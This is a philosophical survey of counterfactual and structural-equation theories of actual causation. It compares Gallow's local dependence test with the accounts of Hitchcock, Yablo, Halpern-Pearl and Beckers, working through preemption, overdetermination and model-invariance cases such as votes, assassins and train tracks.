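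Gallow had another reason for calling the proposal preliminary. The causes and effects so far are all things that happen, such as a shot, a vote or a shattering. Gallow comes to think that local dependence is not enough for causation when the supposed cause or effect is something not happening. The proposal also gives only a sufficient condition, so it can establish that Sammy's vote was a cause but not that the donors' readiness wasn't. Ruling out a cause requires a theory that includes every way of being a cause.

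### Two causes and no backup

In *symmetric overdetermination*, unlike in preemption, both processes reach the effect. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it alone. The equation is E := A or C, with A = C = 1, the same as for Sammy and the legislator who had already decided to vote yes. The breaking therefore doesn't depend on either throw by either test. A chain through the flight of Suzy's rock fails at its last step, because Billy's rock also hits the window and would have broken it anyway.

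That leaves the breaking of the window with no cause so far, which can't be right. Gallow answers that the two throws caused it *jointly*. Changing the pair (A, C) from (1, 1) to (0, 0) makes E = 0 in both the local model and the whole model, so the breaking depends on the pair by both tests.

It matters that the change sets both variables, because this removes both throws. Stephen Yablo denied that the conjunction of the two throws could be the cause, since the window could too easily have broken without it. "Suzy and Billy both threw" is false if just one of them stays at home, and the other's rock still breaks the window. Setting both variables also avoids treating "Suzy threw or Billy threw" as an event in its own right. Andreas and Günther object to such disjunctive events because it is unclear what they are or where and when they take place.

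Without a restriction on joint causes, backups would count as parts of them. In the vote, setting both A and C to 0 gives B = 0 and E = 0, so the bill's passing globally depends on the donors' readiness and Sammy's yes taken together, though on neither alone. The window case has the same pattern, so the but-for test alone would force us to treat the donors' readiness as a joint cause with Sammy's yes. Gallow rules this out by not counting a group as a joint cause if some smaller part of it already causes the effect along part of the same paths. The local test shows that Sammy's yes does this through the direct arrow, so the donors' readiness isn't part of a joint cause. Neither rock-thrower passes the local test alone, so the pair still counts as a joint cause.

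Gallow has a second voting story, "Pay Raise", in which a proposal needs two votes out of three and Franny, Sammy and Tammy all vote for it. The proposal would still pass if one of them changed their vote, but it would fail if any two did. By Gallow's restriction, each pair of votes is a joint cause, but the trio isn't, because it contains a smaller group that is.

The equation E := A or C can hide a difference between two causes. The bottle story reduces to this equation if we model only the throws and leave out the hits. Jonathan Schaffer described cases in which the hidden difference is not an interrupted process. In one, a major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance, and the corporal obeys whoever has the higher rank. If the only values are "silent" and "advance", either order is enough and the officers look symmetrical. If we add "retreat" as a third value, the corporal would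 have retreated had the major ordered it, but nothing the sergeant could have said would have made a difference. The advance therefore depends on the major's ordering an advance rather than a retreat. This dependence is both local and global, since neither officer's order affects the other's. The added contrast identifies the major as the cause, and the one-equation test contributes nothing further.

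### Is each overdeterminer a cause?

In the window case, no further detail distinguishes the two throws. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1965 that we would ordinarily hesitate to say that either of two fatal bullets caused the death. Lewis found it clear only that the two events have an equal claim to be causes, so either both are or neither is. He was content to leave the choice as "spoils to the victor", to be settled by whichever theory does best on clearer cases. Neither throw is a cause on his 1973 theory, but both are on his 1986 and 2000 accounts.

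Woodward replied in 2003, "My guess is that Lewis is wrong about common sense." L. A. Paul and Ned Hall find it perfectly commonsensical that both overdeterminers are causes, and puzzling that neither should be. Gallow sides with Mackie and Lewis, but admits to being in the minority. Halpern, Pearl and Hitchcock require a theory to count each overdeterminer as a cause.

Gallow supports the minority view with the case Pay Raise. It sounds wrong to say that Tammy's vote got the proposal through all by itself, though she may have been part of what did. Andreas and Günther doubt that this carries over to the window, because Suzy's rock was enough to break the glass, whereas one vote out of three was not enough to pass the proposal. If "all by itself" means "without needing help", the phrase is true of Suzy's throw but not of Tammy's vote.

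Andreas and Günther (2022) use this kind of sufficiency instead of dependence in their own theory. They start from a model that contains the equation but no information about which neurons fire. When they set one overdetermining neuron to fire, the equation implies that E fires. That makes the neuron a cause, without supposing that it or its partner had not fired.

They also find a tension in Gallow's talk of joint causes. Suppose that a neuron fires only if both A and C fire. It depends on each of them, so on Gallow's theory each is individually a cause, although neither could have made it fire without the other. In overdetermination, either neuron alone could have produced the effect, yet Gallow is inclined to call them causes only together. The formal definition in Gallow's published 2021 theory conflicts with that inclination. As Andreas and Günther read it, every member of a joint cause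 is a cause without qualification, so Suzy's throw caused the window to break.

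## How does it compare with other ways of holding facts fixed?

The local test counts Sammy's yes as a cause because it holds Tammy's vote at no. Gallow remarks that almost everyone who builds a theory of causation on structural equations treats preemption similarly, by holding the backup at its actual value. The theories differ over what else can be held fixed. The local test fixes all of the effect's other parents, while the global test fixes nothing. A theory could also allow fixing only some of the parents, fixing variables further back, or setting a variable to a value it didn't have.

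### Active routes

In Hitchcock's main example of preemption, a trainee assassin shoots his victim while a supervisor waits to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The equations are the same as for the vote with the donors' readiness fixed at 1. To show that the trainee's shot was a cause, Hitchcock supposes that the trainee had not shot *and the supervisor had still not shot*, in which case the victim would have lived.

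His definition extends this idea to any number of paths. A *route* from C to E is a sequence of variables that starts with C and ends with E, in which each variable is a parent of the next. To test a route:

1. Find every variable that lies on some other route from C to E but not on this one.
2. Set each of them to its actual value.
3. Change C to another value and solve for E.

The route is *active* if and only if changing C to some other value changes E. On Hitchcock's theory, one event causes another if and only if an active route connects their variables in an appropriate model.

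The direct route from Sammy's vote to the bill is active, because the bill fails without his yes when Tammy's vote is held at no, so his yes is a cause. The route through Tammy leaves no other variable to hold fixed. It is inactive, because the bill still passes when we change Sammy's vote. The donors' only route also runs through Tammy, and it is inactive because the bill passes whether or not they are ready to press her.

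For a direct arrow, Hitchcock's test always gives the same result as the local test, although it may fix fewer variables. Suppose C is a parent of E. Any other parent of E that is a descendant of C lies on another route from C to E, so Hitchcock's test sets it to its actual value. The remaining parents keep their actual values because changing C doesn't affect them. Both tests therefore compute E from the new value of C and the actual values of E's other parents, so the direct route is active if and only if E locally depends on C.

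On longer routes, an active route and a chain of local dependence can come apart in both directions. When Tammy is a follower (E := B or C, with B := C), the route from Sammy through Tammy to the bill is active. The only other route is the direct arrow, which contains no variable to hold fixed, so Hitchcock's test reduces to the global test. But no chain of local dependence follows this route. With Sammy's vote held at yes, the bill passes whatever Tammy does. Hitchcock concedes that there is a loophole here, since his test cannot cancel the influence of a direct arrow. He defends it on the ground that a direct route is too closely bound up with the others for anyone to separate them. (He relies on it in the case of a hiker and a falling boulder, which comes up later.)

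The opposite disagreement arises in a case where a clerk has to carry a bill to the governor. He can stay put (D = 0), use the east door (D = 1) or use the west door (D = 2), and the bill arrives (E = 1) unless he stays put. Sammy is blocking the east door (C = 1), so the clerk uses the west one. The equation for the clerk's choice is D := 1 + C. His choice locally depends on Sammy's position, and the bill's arrival locally depends on his choice, because the bill would not arrive if he stayed put. Yet if Sammy moved, the clerk would use the east door and the bill would still arrive, so the route is inactive by Hitchcock's test. That test follows a single change along the whole route, whereas the local steps compare the west door with different alternatives, the east door in the first step and staying put in the second.

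Hitchcock also has a weaker condition for people who think that each of two overdetermining events is a cause. It lets us set variables off the route to values they didn't have, as long as this leaves every variable after C on the route at its actual value when C is unchanged. If two legislators have independently decided to vote yes and one vote is enough, we may set one vote to no, because the bill still passes. Whether it passes then depends on the other vote. The donors in the original story don't meet this condition. The bill would depend on them only if we set Sammy's vote to no, but that would change Tammy's vote, which is on their route. Hitchcock grants that the weaker condition is less intuitive and less well motivated than his main one.

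### De facto dependence

Stephen Yablo proposed a more general test in 2002. He compares preemption with a *finkish* disposition, one that would disappear in the circumstances that should reveal it. For example, a sorcerer might be ready to harden a fragile glass the moment anyone struck it. The glass is fragile now, even though striking it wouldn't break it. Similarly, given that Tammy votes no, the bill needs Sammy's yes, but removing his yes would also remove Tammy's no, which is the reason his yes was needed.

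An event e *de facto depends* on an event c if and only if, for some suitable fact G, e would not have occurred if c had not occurred and G had still held. In the vote, G is the fact that Tammy votes no. When an effect locally depends on a cause, the actual values of the effect's other parents are always a candidate for G.

Yablo needs the word "suitable" in this definition to exclude facts that create an artificial need for the cause. For example, it is true that the bill passes only if the donors are ready, but merely in the sense that both things happened. If we held that fact fixed and supposed the donors unready, the bill would fail, and their readiness would count as a cause. The same trick would make any event depend on any other. A structural equation model already excludes this particular trick, because one can fix only the values of single variables, and this fact relates two of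 them.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out both versions and replaces them with a simpler one. In the 2015 version, where C may be one variable or several, C = c is an actual cause of E = e if and only if:

1. C = c and E = e both actually hold.
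2. For some set W of other variables and some alternative values c′, setting C to c′ *and every variable in W to its actual value* gives E a value other than e.
3. No smaller part of C = c satisfies the first two conditions.

Halpern calls W, its values and c′ together a *witness*. The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

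The 2005 version has the same first and third conditions, but its second condition is more permissive and has two parts. We divide the model's variables into a group W and a group Z that contains C.

- *Necessity.* For some alternative values c′ and some values w, *which need not be actual*, setting C to c′ and W to w gives E a value other than e.
- *Sufficiency.* If C keeps its value c, then E = e still holds when we set any of the variables in W to their values in w and any of those in Z to their actual values.

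These definitions allow only variables with equations to be causes, and Sammy's vote has no equation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) gives the standard remedy, which is to add an outside variable and an equation that sets the original variable equal to it. The donors' readiness needs the same treatment.

Under the 2015 definition, Sammy's yes vote is a cause, with Tammy's vote as W. The donors' readiness isn't a cause, because the bill would still pass without it whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Changing both the donors' readiness and Sammy's vote does make the bill fail, but the third condition excludes the pair because Sammy's vote by itself satisfies the second condition.

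Under the 2005 definition, Sammy's yes is again a cause, with the same W. The donors' readiness is still not a cause, but it now satisfies the necessity part, because if we set Sammy's vote to no, the bill passes when the donors are ready and fails when they aren't. The sufficiency part fails because it also requires the bill to pass when we return Tammy's vote to its actual value of no. With both votes at no, the bill fails whether or not the donors are ready.

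### From local dependence to a Halpern-Pearl cause

If E = e locally depends on C = c, then C = c is an actual cause of E = e under the 2015 definition. The proof checks the three conditions:

1. Local dependence concerns actual values, so C = c and E = e both hold.
2. By the definition of local dependence, there is a value c* that changes E in the local model. Let W be all of E's other parents. In the whole model, set C to c* and every variable in W to its actual value. E's own equation is still in place and receives the same inputs as in the local model, so E takes a value other than e.
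3. C is a single variable, so the only smaller part is the empty set. With nothing to change, holding variables at their actual values leaves every other variable as it was, and E stays at e. The empty set therefore fails the second condition.

The result also covers the 2001 and 2005 versions, because C is a single variable. Halpern proves that if a single variable's value is a cause under the 2015 definition, or part of one, then it is a cause under both earlier versions. Global dependence is also enough, because we can leave W empty and change C while holding nothing fixed. Both of Gallow's tests are special cases of Halpern's second condition, which also allows W to be any set of variables between these extremes, or to include variables further back in the model.

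The converse is false, since some causes under Halpern's 2015 definition fail the local test. In the chain with D := C and E := D, C = 1 is a cause under that definition with nothing held fixed (W is empty), but E depends on C only globally. The same can happen when the cause is a parent of the effect, as in the Tammy the follower example, where Sammy's yes passes Halpern's test with nothing held fixed but fails the local test.

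Some Halpern-Pearl causes pass neither of Gallow's tests. In the two-assassins case, the victim's death depends neither locally nor globally on the first assassin's shot. Halpern's definition counts her shot as a cause in a single step, because if we hold the second assassin's shot at 0, remove hers, and apply the other equations, the victim survives. The local approach needs a chain of local dependences to reach the same result.

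### Sufficiency in one equation and across the system

Beckers makes a similar distinction between one equation and the whole system, but applies it to what is enough to bring about an effect. He starts from the old idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Pearl had meant to make this idea precise with causal models, but Beckers thinks later work on the Halpern-Pearl definitions ignored it and concentrated on examples.

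Beckers has three main notions of sufficiency. As before, C may be one variable or several.

- C = c is *directly sufficient* for E = e if setting C to c gives E = e whatever values we give to all the other variables.
- C = c is *strongly sufficient* for E = e if a series of directly sufficient steps leads from one to the other. Each step may fix several variables at once.
- C = c is *weakly sufficient* for E = e if setting C to c and letting the other equations run gives E = e for every assignment of values from outside the model.

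Direct sufficiency for a single effect depends only on that effect's equation, while weak sufficiency depends on all the equations in the model. Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency.

Sammy's yes is directly sufficient for the bill to pass, because one yes is enough whatever anyone else does. The donors' readiness is weakly sufficient. If Sammy votes yes, the bill passes, and if he votes no, the donors press Tammy and it still passes. But their readiness isn't directly sufficient, because the bill would fail if we set both votes to no. It isn't strongly sufficient either, because it doesn't determine how Tammy votes.

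Beckers defines causation by adding a necessity condition to sufficiency. Some set of actual facts must be sufficient for the effect together with C = c but not together with some alternative C = c′. If sufficiency is weak, the donors' readiness counts as a cause, because without it nothing guarantees that the bill will pass. Beckers rejects the weak version because it makes the same kind of mistake in the bottle example, where it counts Billy's throw as a cause. If sufficiency is direct, Sammy's yes is a cause and the donors' readiness isn't. But then only parents can be causes, so in the model with D := C and E := D, C would not cause E. Beckers therefore prefers strong sufficiency, and also requires that the alternative value not be sufficient along any part of the same network of variables. This version gives the right answers in all these cases.

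If E locally depends on C, then C causes E under the direct version. With E's other parents held at their actual values, E's equation gives e when C = c and a different value when C is changed to some other value. The converse is false, because C can cause E even when E doesn't locally depend on C. Suppose two people independently vote yes on a bill, and either vote is enough to pass it. Each vote is directly sufficient for the bill to pass and its absence is not, so each is a cause, although the bill's passage doesn't locally depend on either vote.

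Beckers also proves that Halpern's 2015 definition belongs to his family of definitions. It results from requiring weak sufficiency only under the actual outside conditions, rather than under all possible ones. The table compares the main definitions.

| Candidate cause of the bill's passing, or of E = 1 | Local dependence | Active route (Hitchcock) | Halpern-Pearl 2005 | Modified version (Halpern) | Strong sufficiency (Beckers) |
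|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sammy's yes, Tammy a substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Donors' readiness, Tammy a substitute | No | No | No | No | No |
| C = 1, with D := C and E := D | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sammy's yes, Tammy a follower | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tammy's yes, Tammy a follower | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Either of two independent yes votes | No | No | Yes | Only as part of a cause | Yes |

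The definitions differ most on the follower's own vote. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Tammy's yes is not even part of a cause, because the bill depends on Sammy's vote alone. Rosenberg and Glymour objected in 2018 with an example in which gang members obey an order to join their leader in shooting a man, and any one shot would have been fatal. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. Rosenberg and Glymour called this "a morally intolerable result" but reported that Halpern accepts it. Beckers also counts it against the definition.

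### Are the rules fitted to the verdicts?

With so many choices of what to hold fixed, a theorist can pick the one that gives the desired answers. The history of the Halpern-Pearl definitions gives this suspicion some support. In 2003 Hopkins and Pearl described a prisoner who dies if one man loads a gun and a second fires it, or if a third man fires his own gun. The first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counted loading the first gun as a cause of death, even though nobody fired it. (Hitchcock's weaker condition gives the same result, since the prisoner still dies if we suppose that the second man fires and the third doesn't.) The 2005 revision added a restriction to handle this case.

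In a later counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, so the equation has the same form as the equation for two votes that are each sufficient. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, which most people deny. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone were not enough and added assumptions about what normally happens. Andreas and Günther see a general pattern in which counterexamples have pushed counterfactual theories step by step away from their core idea. Beckers doubts that testing theories against examples can ever settle the matter, because "there are too many examples and even more intuitions".

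Halpern admits that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful. But he gives a reason for the 2015 restriction that doesn't depend on a list of cases. To explain why Suzy rather than Billy broke the bottle, we point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. We appeal to what happened, so a test should hold variables only at values they actually had. The restriction gives a theorist fewer options and removes some odd results. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 definition, the two losing votes are not causes of the victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes. Under the 2015 definition, they are not causes in either election.

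Hitchcock can reply that the graph determines which variables to hold fixed. We don't need to know beforehand that the trainee's shot kept the supervisor from shooting, only how the variables depend on one another. But his theory requires an *appropriate* model, and one of his conditions is that the model leave out possibilities we consider too remote. We therefore regain much of the freedom his test removes when we choose which variables to include.

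Beckers responds by starting with a principle and turning to examples afterwards. This only partly works, because the principle gives him twelve definitions, several of them equivalent, and he chooses among the rest largely by using Halpern and Pearl's own cases. He also asks for consistency, which is harder to tailor to individual intuitions. In one test, he changes the prisoner example so that both guns fire. Under the 2015 definition, loading the second man's gun is part of a cause if the second man decides for himself to fire, but not if he fires only because the third man does. Beckers finds no good reason for the difference, and on his own definition loading the gun is a cause in both versions. The local test also treats the two versions alike, because it uses only the equation for the death and the actual values, which are the same in both. Under that test, however, loading the gun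 is not a cause in either version, since the third man's shot is enough for the death.

Once we have a model, the local test determines what to hold fixed. I think this is its best defence against the charge that its rules were chosen to produce the desired verdicts, but this defence covers only the test, not the choice of model.

 Gallow's full theory also needs rules for chains and joint causes, and Gallow chooses them partly because they agree with widely shared causal judgements.

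The local test can also miss causes that people on all sides want to count. In an example from Clark Glymour and colleagues, five ranch hands vote on whether to stay at the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first stands alone against the other four, the first hand's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so all five go. Halpern and Beckers both judge that the first two votes are causes and the other three are not.

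The outcome locally depends on the first vote, because changing it leaves a majority of four for the campfire. It doesn't depend on the second vote, because if the second ranch hand had voted for the campfire, the first would have been the only one voting for the round-up, which would still have won. Halpern's 2015 definition likewise makes only the first vote a cause by itself, but Beckers points out that the definition also makes every other vote part of a cause, including the three against the round-up. Beckers's own definition gives the expected answer with the original variables.

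Halpern gets that answer by adding a variable for each of the three parts of the voting rule, recording whether that part applied and which outcome it favoured. With these variables, the local approach gives the same answer. When the other two parts of the rule are held as they were, the round-up depends on the agreement between the first two ranch hands, and their agreement depends on the second one's vote. A chain of local dependence now runs from the second vote to the round-up, although the vote itself hasn't changed.

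## Does the answer change with the variables in the model?

Adding three variables to the ranch hands' vote created a chain of local dependence where there had been none. Removing variables can change the result of the local test too, even when the smaller model implies nothing false about the variables that remain. The two assassins show how. In their model, the second assassin takes aim (A), the first fires (C), her bullet is in flight (D), the second fires (B), and the dictator dies (E):

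- D := C
- B := A and not C
- E := B or D

A and C are both 1. As before, the death does not locally depend on the first assassin's shot, because C is not in E's equation.

If we leave out the bullet by replacing D with C, the equation for E becomes E := B or C. The model then has the same equations as the one for Sammy and Tammy, so the death now locally depends on the shot, just as the bill's passing locally depends on Sammy's yes.

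We can instead keep the bullet and leave out the second assassin. He has taken aim, so we can replace A with 1, and B's equation becomes B := not C. Substituting this for B gives E := not C or D. The dictator dies if the first assassin doesn't fire (because the second then will) or if her bullet is in flight. C is a parent of E in this model, but with D held at 1, changing C to 0 leaves E at 1. The death therefore doesn't locally depend on the shot, but a chain of two local dependences still connects them. D depends on C, and E depends on D, because with C held at 1, changing D to 0 makes E = 0.

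| Model | Equations | E locally depends on C | E globally depends on C | Chain of local steps from C to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | E := B or D; D := C; B := A and not C | No | No | Yes, through D |
| Without D | E := B or C; B := A and not C | Yes | No | Yes, in one step |
| Without A and B | E := not C or D; D := C | No | No | Yes, through D |

Global dependence must be the same in all three models. We replaced B and D with the values their equations give, and those are the values they take when we intervene on C. We replaced A with its actual value, which it keeps under the intervention because it is exogenous. The remaining variables therefore respond to C as they did before, and E stays at 1.

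### Which variables can go?

Removing some variables leaves a model that misdescribes the system. Gallow gives two rules for removing variables without this result. Both require every equation to be surjective, meaning that it can yield each of its variable's values, because an equation should specify the circumstances in which its variable would take each value. The equation D := 1 + C for the clerk with two doors fails this requirement, because D = 0 stood for staying put and no value of C produces it. We can repair the example by adding a variable A for whether anyone sends the clerk at all, with A = 1 and D := A × (1 + C). This leaves the local steps and Hitchcock's inactive route unchanged.

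*Exogenous Reduction* deletes a variable that has no equation and substitutes its actual value wherever it appeared. Any variable that had no other parent becomes exogenous and keeps its actual value. If every remaining equation can still yield each of its variable's values, the deleted variable was *inessential*, and the smaller model is correct if the larger one was. This is why a model of a match can leave out the oxygen in a room that has some. Whether a variable is inessential can depend on its actual value. If the second assassin had not taken aim, replacing A with 0 would have made B equal to 0 whatever the first assassin did, so A would have been essential.

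*Endogenous Reduction* applies to a variable that has an equation, exactly one parent and at most one child, as long as the parent is not also a parent of the child. It removes the variable and substitutes the right-hand side of its equation for it. If the remaining equations meet the same requirement, the variable was inessential and the smaller model is also correct.

In the assassins' model, D satisfies these conditions from the start. B has two parents, so it satisfies them only once we remove A. But we cannot remove both B and D, since E's equation would then be E := not C or C, which is 1 whatever C is. In the bottle example, Suzy's hit has two children, Billy's hit and the shattering, so we cannot remove it, and her throw stays two steps away from the shattering.

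The condition on parents rules out removing Tammy's vote from the model, which the requirement on equations would allow. If we substitute for Tammy's vote in the equation for the bill, we get E := (A and not C) or C, which simplifies to E := A or C. This equation can yield both 0 and 1, so it meets the requirement on equations. But the donors' readiness and Sammy's vote now have the same role and the same value, so on any theory either both are causes or neither is. Since only Sammy's vote was a cause, Gallow concludes that the smaller model is incorrect. It represents the donors and Sammy as acting on the bill along separate paths, but those paths meet at Tammy's vote.

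Given these rules, Gallow requires theories of causation to satisfy *model invariance*. If two correct models both contain C and E, a theory must give the same verdict in both on whether C = c caused E = e. The ranch hands example doesn't test this requirement, because each of the three added variables has more than one parent and so can't be removed under the rules.

### Two treatments of the backup

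Removing a variable can create or destroy a single step of local dependence, but it cannot change whether a chain of local steps connects two remaining variables. This holds for Exogenous Reduction because we already hold the deleted variable at its actual value when we test for local dependence on another parent, so writing that value into the equation doesn't change the result.

For Endogenous Reduction, suppose V lies between its parent P and its child Q:

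1. If Q locally depends on V, some other value of V changes Q. V's equation can yield that value, so some value of P produces it. In the smaller model, giving P that value changes Q.
2. If changing P changes Q in the smaller model, it must change V in the larger one, because P reaches Q only through V. In the larger model, V therefore locally depends on P, and Q locally depends on V.

Two steps become one, and no chain is gained or lost. The first part of the argument needs the requirement on equations because, without it, Q might depend on V only because of a value that P never produces. This happens when the clerk's only possible choices are the two doors.

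The modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us hold any variables at their actual values, gives a different result. In the five-variable model, it counts the first assassin's shot as a cause because we can hold the second assassin's shot at 0. The first shot is still a cause after we remove A. Once we remove B as well, D is the only variable left to hold fixed. Setting C to 0 then leaves E at 1 whether we hold D at 1 or leave it free, so the first shot is no longer a cause.

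Allowing D a value it didn't have would not help, because E := not C or D gives 1 whenever C is 0. The 2005 definition therefore fails here too. The smaller model also produces an odd combination of verdicts under the modified definition. The shot caused the bullet to be in flight, and the bullet's being in flight caused the death, but the shot didn't cause the death. Gallow's general point is that a theory can't rely on holding the backup fixed if a correct model may leave the backup out. (Lewis's chains have the opposite weakness, since they need the bullet.)

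### What makes an equation correct?

The local test applies a single equation to a combination of values that might never occur, such as two no votes. An equation can fit the actual values and still be wrong, as when it makes the weather depend on umbrellas. In *A Theory of Structural Determination* (2016), Gallow examines the usual view, shared by Hitchcock and Woodward, that an equation is correct when the counterfactuals it summarises are true.

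The answer needs care even before we consider Gallow's main objection, because counterfactual conditionals don't chain together on the standard semantics. Suppose a rifleman fires if and only if his captain gives the order, and a deserter dies if and only if the rifleman fires. The captain actually stays silent. Suppose also that the rifleman would fire if the captain gave the order, and that the deserter would die if the rifleman fired. It doesn't follow that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order, unless we add the premise that the deserter would die if the captain gave the order *and* the rifleman fired.

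There is a similar gap for exogenous variables. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy doesn't, and either throw would break it. All the counterfactuals about the window could be true even if Suzy would have kept her rock had Billy thrown his. A model whose only equation is for the window would then be wrong, because it implies that her throw doesn't depend on his. We therefore have to add the requirement that each exogenous variable would keep its value whatever values the others took.

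Gallow argues that even these additions don't secure modularity, the possibility of changing one equation while leaving the rest intact. They guarantee that if the captain had given the order, the deserter would have died, but not that the death would still have depended on whether the rifleman fired. That requires a nested counterfactual: if the captain had given the order, then if the rifleman had not fired, the deserter would have lived. We could add this to the list, but we would then need similar counterfactuals for a second intervention, a third, and so on. Since we can set a variable, change it back and start again without limit, no finite list is enough.

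Gallow's own account starts with a set of possible worlds in which the equation holds. If we start from any world in the set and suppose that the other variables in the model have any values, we must reach only worlds in the set. The equation then still holds after any number of interventions on those variables. An intervention on the rifleman takes us outside the set for his equation but keeps us inside the sets for the others. Bribing the captain to order him to fire is not an intervention on the rifleman, because his equation still holds.

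This account is closer to the counterfactual one than it first appears. The smallest set that meets Gallow's condition contains the actual world and the worlds we can reach from it by a finite series of suppositions. An equation holds throughout that set exactly when all the corresponding nested counterfactuals are true, however deep the nesting. Hitchcock could therefore accept the objection and say that an equation summarises infinitely many counterfactuals.

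The objection also does not undermine the local test on its own. To find that the bill locally depends on Sammy's yes, we need only the counterfactual that the bill would have failed if he and Tammy had both voted no. The original list already includes that counterfactual. Modularity matters when we want to treat the altered model as correct and ask further questions about it.

In a later paper, Gallow left out the condition on repeated suppositions for simplicity. Wolfgang Schwarz showed that this caused trouble in the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023). In Schwarz's example, you decline a bet that a certain past event never happened. The laws of nature have a general form with two possible versions. Under the actual version, the universe's initial state leads to the event and to your declining the bet. Under the other, the same initial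 state leads to a history in which the event doesn't happen and you accept. One equation for this case is that you win if you bet, the initial state is as it was, and the laws have the general form and are never violated. This equation holds in the nearest worlds for every combination of values. Since the last two conditions are actually met, it implies that you would have won by betting against an event that really happened.

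Gallow replied in the comments that the 2016 condition excludes this equation, because the equation fails once we make a further supposition from one of those worlds. Schwarz agreed that the condition helps but found the condition strange. If a supposed change requires a miracle, the resulting world may well have a different causal structure from ours, and it isn't obvious why a model that is correct in our world must also be correct in that one.

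Hall raises a different problem about truth-conditions. The main complaint in *Structural Equations and Causation* (Hall 2007) is that the standard approach doesn't distinguish a system's default states from departures from them, but McDonald reports that Hall also blames some bad models on a failure to say how the change in a counterfactual is supposed to come about. A barometer might have given a higher reading because the air pressure was higher or because someone had interfered with its mechanism. There would have been no storm in the first case, but there still would have been one in the second. We need the second case to test whether the reading causes the storm, but we can't say why without explaining which changes count as interventions.

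Woodward defines interventions in causal terms, so his account can clarify causation but can't reduce it to something non-causal. Luke Glynn has argued that Lewis's small miracles work just as well as interventions. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*, answered Hall's criticisms and argued against his alternative theory.

### How many trains could there be?

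McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even when we know what the variables stand for, an equation is accurate only relative to a range of possibilities. In one example, Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. In one model of the case, she pecks if and only if the chip is red. If we take the factory's output for granted, this equation is accurate, because a red chip could only be scarlet. If the chip could have been any colour, the equation is inaccurate, because the chip might have been another shade of red and she wouldn't have pecked.

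The same relativity affects whether two variables concern distinct matters. In an example from McDonald's survey of the field, someone switches a lever and sends a train down the right-hand track, but the left-hand track would also have taken it to the station. Most people deny that switching the lever caused the train to arrive. Let S be 1 if the lever points right, R and L be 1 if the right and left tracks are occupied, and E be 1 if a train arrives:

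- R := S
- L := not S
- E := L or R

With S = 1, R depends on the lever, and the arrival depends on R when we hold L at 0. So there is a chain of local steps from the lever to the arrival. In the last step, we set R to 0 as well, which leaves both tracks empty. If there is exactly one train and it has to take one of the tracks, this can't happen, and the two tracks should be a single variable with the values "left" and "right". The arrival doesn't depend on that variable, since the train gets there either way. If the number of trains could vary, we can use two variables, and there is again a chain from the lever to the arrival.

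The choice of variables for the train affects only the chain of local steps, not the result of the global test. Setting S to 0 puts the train on the left-hand track, and it still arrives.

The example also creates a difficulty for Gallow's rules. If we remove A from the assassins' model, the train's model has the same equations and actual values, with S in place of C, R in place of D and L in place of B. If both models are correct, a theory that uses only equations and values must therefore treat the lever like the first assassin's shot. The models differ if we include the background, because the second assassin's aim is a parent only of his own shot, whereas a variable for the train's approach would be a parent of both tracks. But Exogenous Reduction lets us delete both variables, which removes the difference. To separate the cases, one can insist on a single variable for the tracks, add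 information about default states, or reject the removal of A.

McDonald responds to this relativity by making causation itself relative. On this view, switching the lever caused the arrival given one range of possibilities but not given another. Once we choose a range, what causes what isn't up to us, but no choice gives the uniquely correct causal structure. McDonald admits that this is a disadvantage for anyone who thinks causal facts are settled without qualification.

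### Is model invariance a fair demand?

A theory whose verdicts vary from one model to another can still give a final answer. It can count C = c as a cause of E = e if *some* correct model yields that verdict, or only if *all* correct models containing C and E do. McDonald reports that most theories take the first option and that Hall takes the second. In the assassins' case, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the right answer under the first option, because the shot is a cause in the five-variable model. It gives the wrong answer under the second, because the shot isn't a cause in the model without A and B.

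Gallow objects that the first option makes it hard to show that something is *not* a cause, since one would have to check every correct model, and that the second makes it equally hard to show that something is a cause. Under model invariance, checking one correct model would settle the question either way. This convenience doesn't show that a theory without model invariance is false. McDonald likewise finds it unclear what is wrong with disagreement between models if a theory's final verdict takes all of them into account.

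The first option has a more serious problem, however, if any range of possibilities is allowed. The factory model makes the chip's redness a cause of Alice's pecking, although she would not have pecked at another shade of red. In another of McDonald's examples, adapted from Carolina Sartorio, the Prince of Wales has promised to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose that the greenhouse is open only while the biscuits are out, and that it is too far from the tearoom for him to do both. A model with the two alternatives "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is accurate relative to those facts, and it makes his eating biscuits a cause of the plant's death. Under the first option, one such model is enough for causation, unless the theory restricts which possibilities count.

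Another argument for invariance is that merely enriching a model shouldn't overturn the causal relations it already captures, which McDonald reports was Hall's view. The model without the second assassin is less detailed than the full model, but it gives the same value of E for every combination of C and D. But this agreement isn't enough on its own, because E := A or C also agrees with the full voting model for every combination of A and C, and Gallow rejects it. The 2016 conditions for a correct model don't exclude it, since they concern only the variables in the model.

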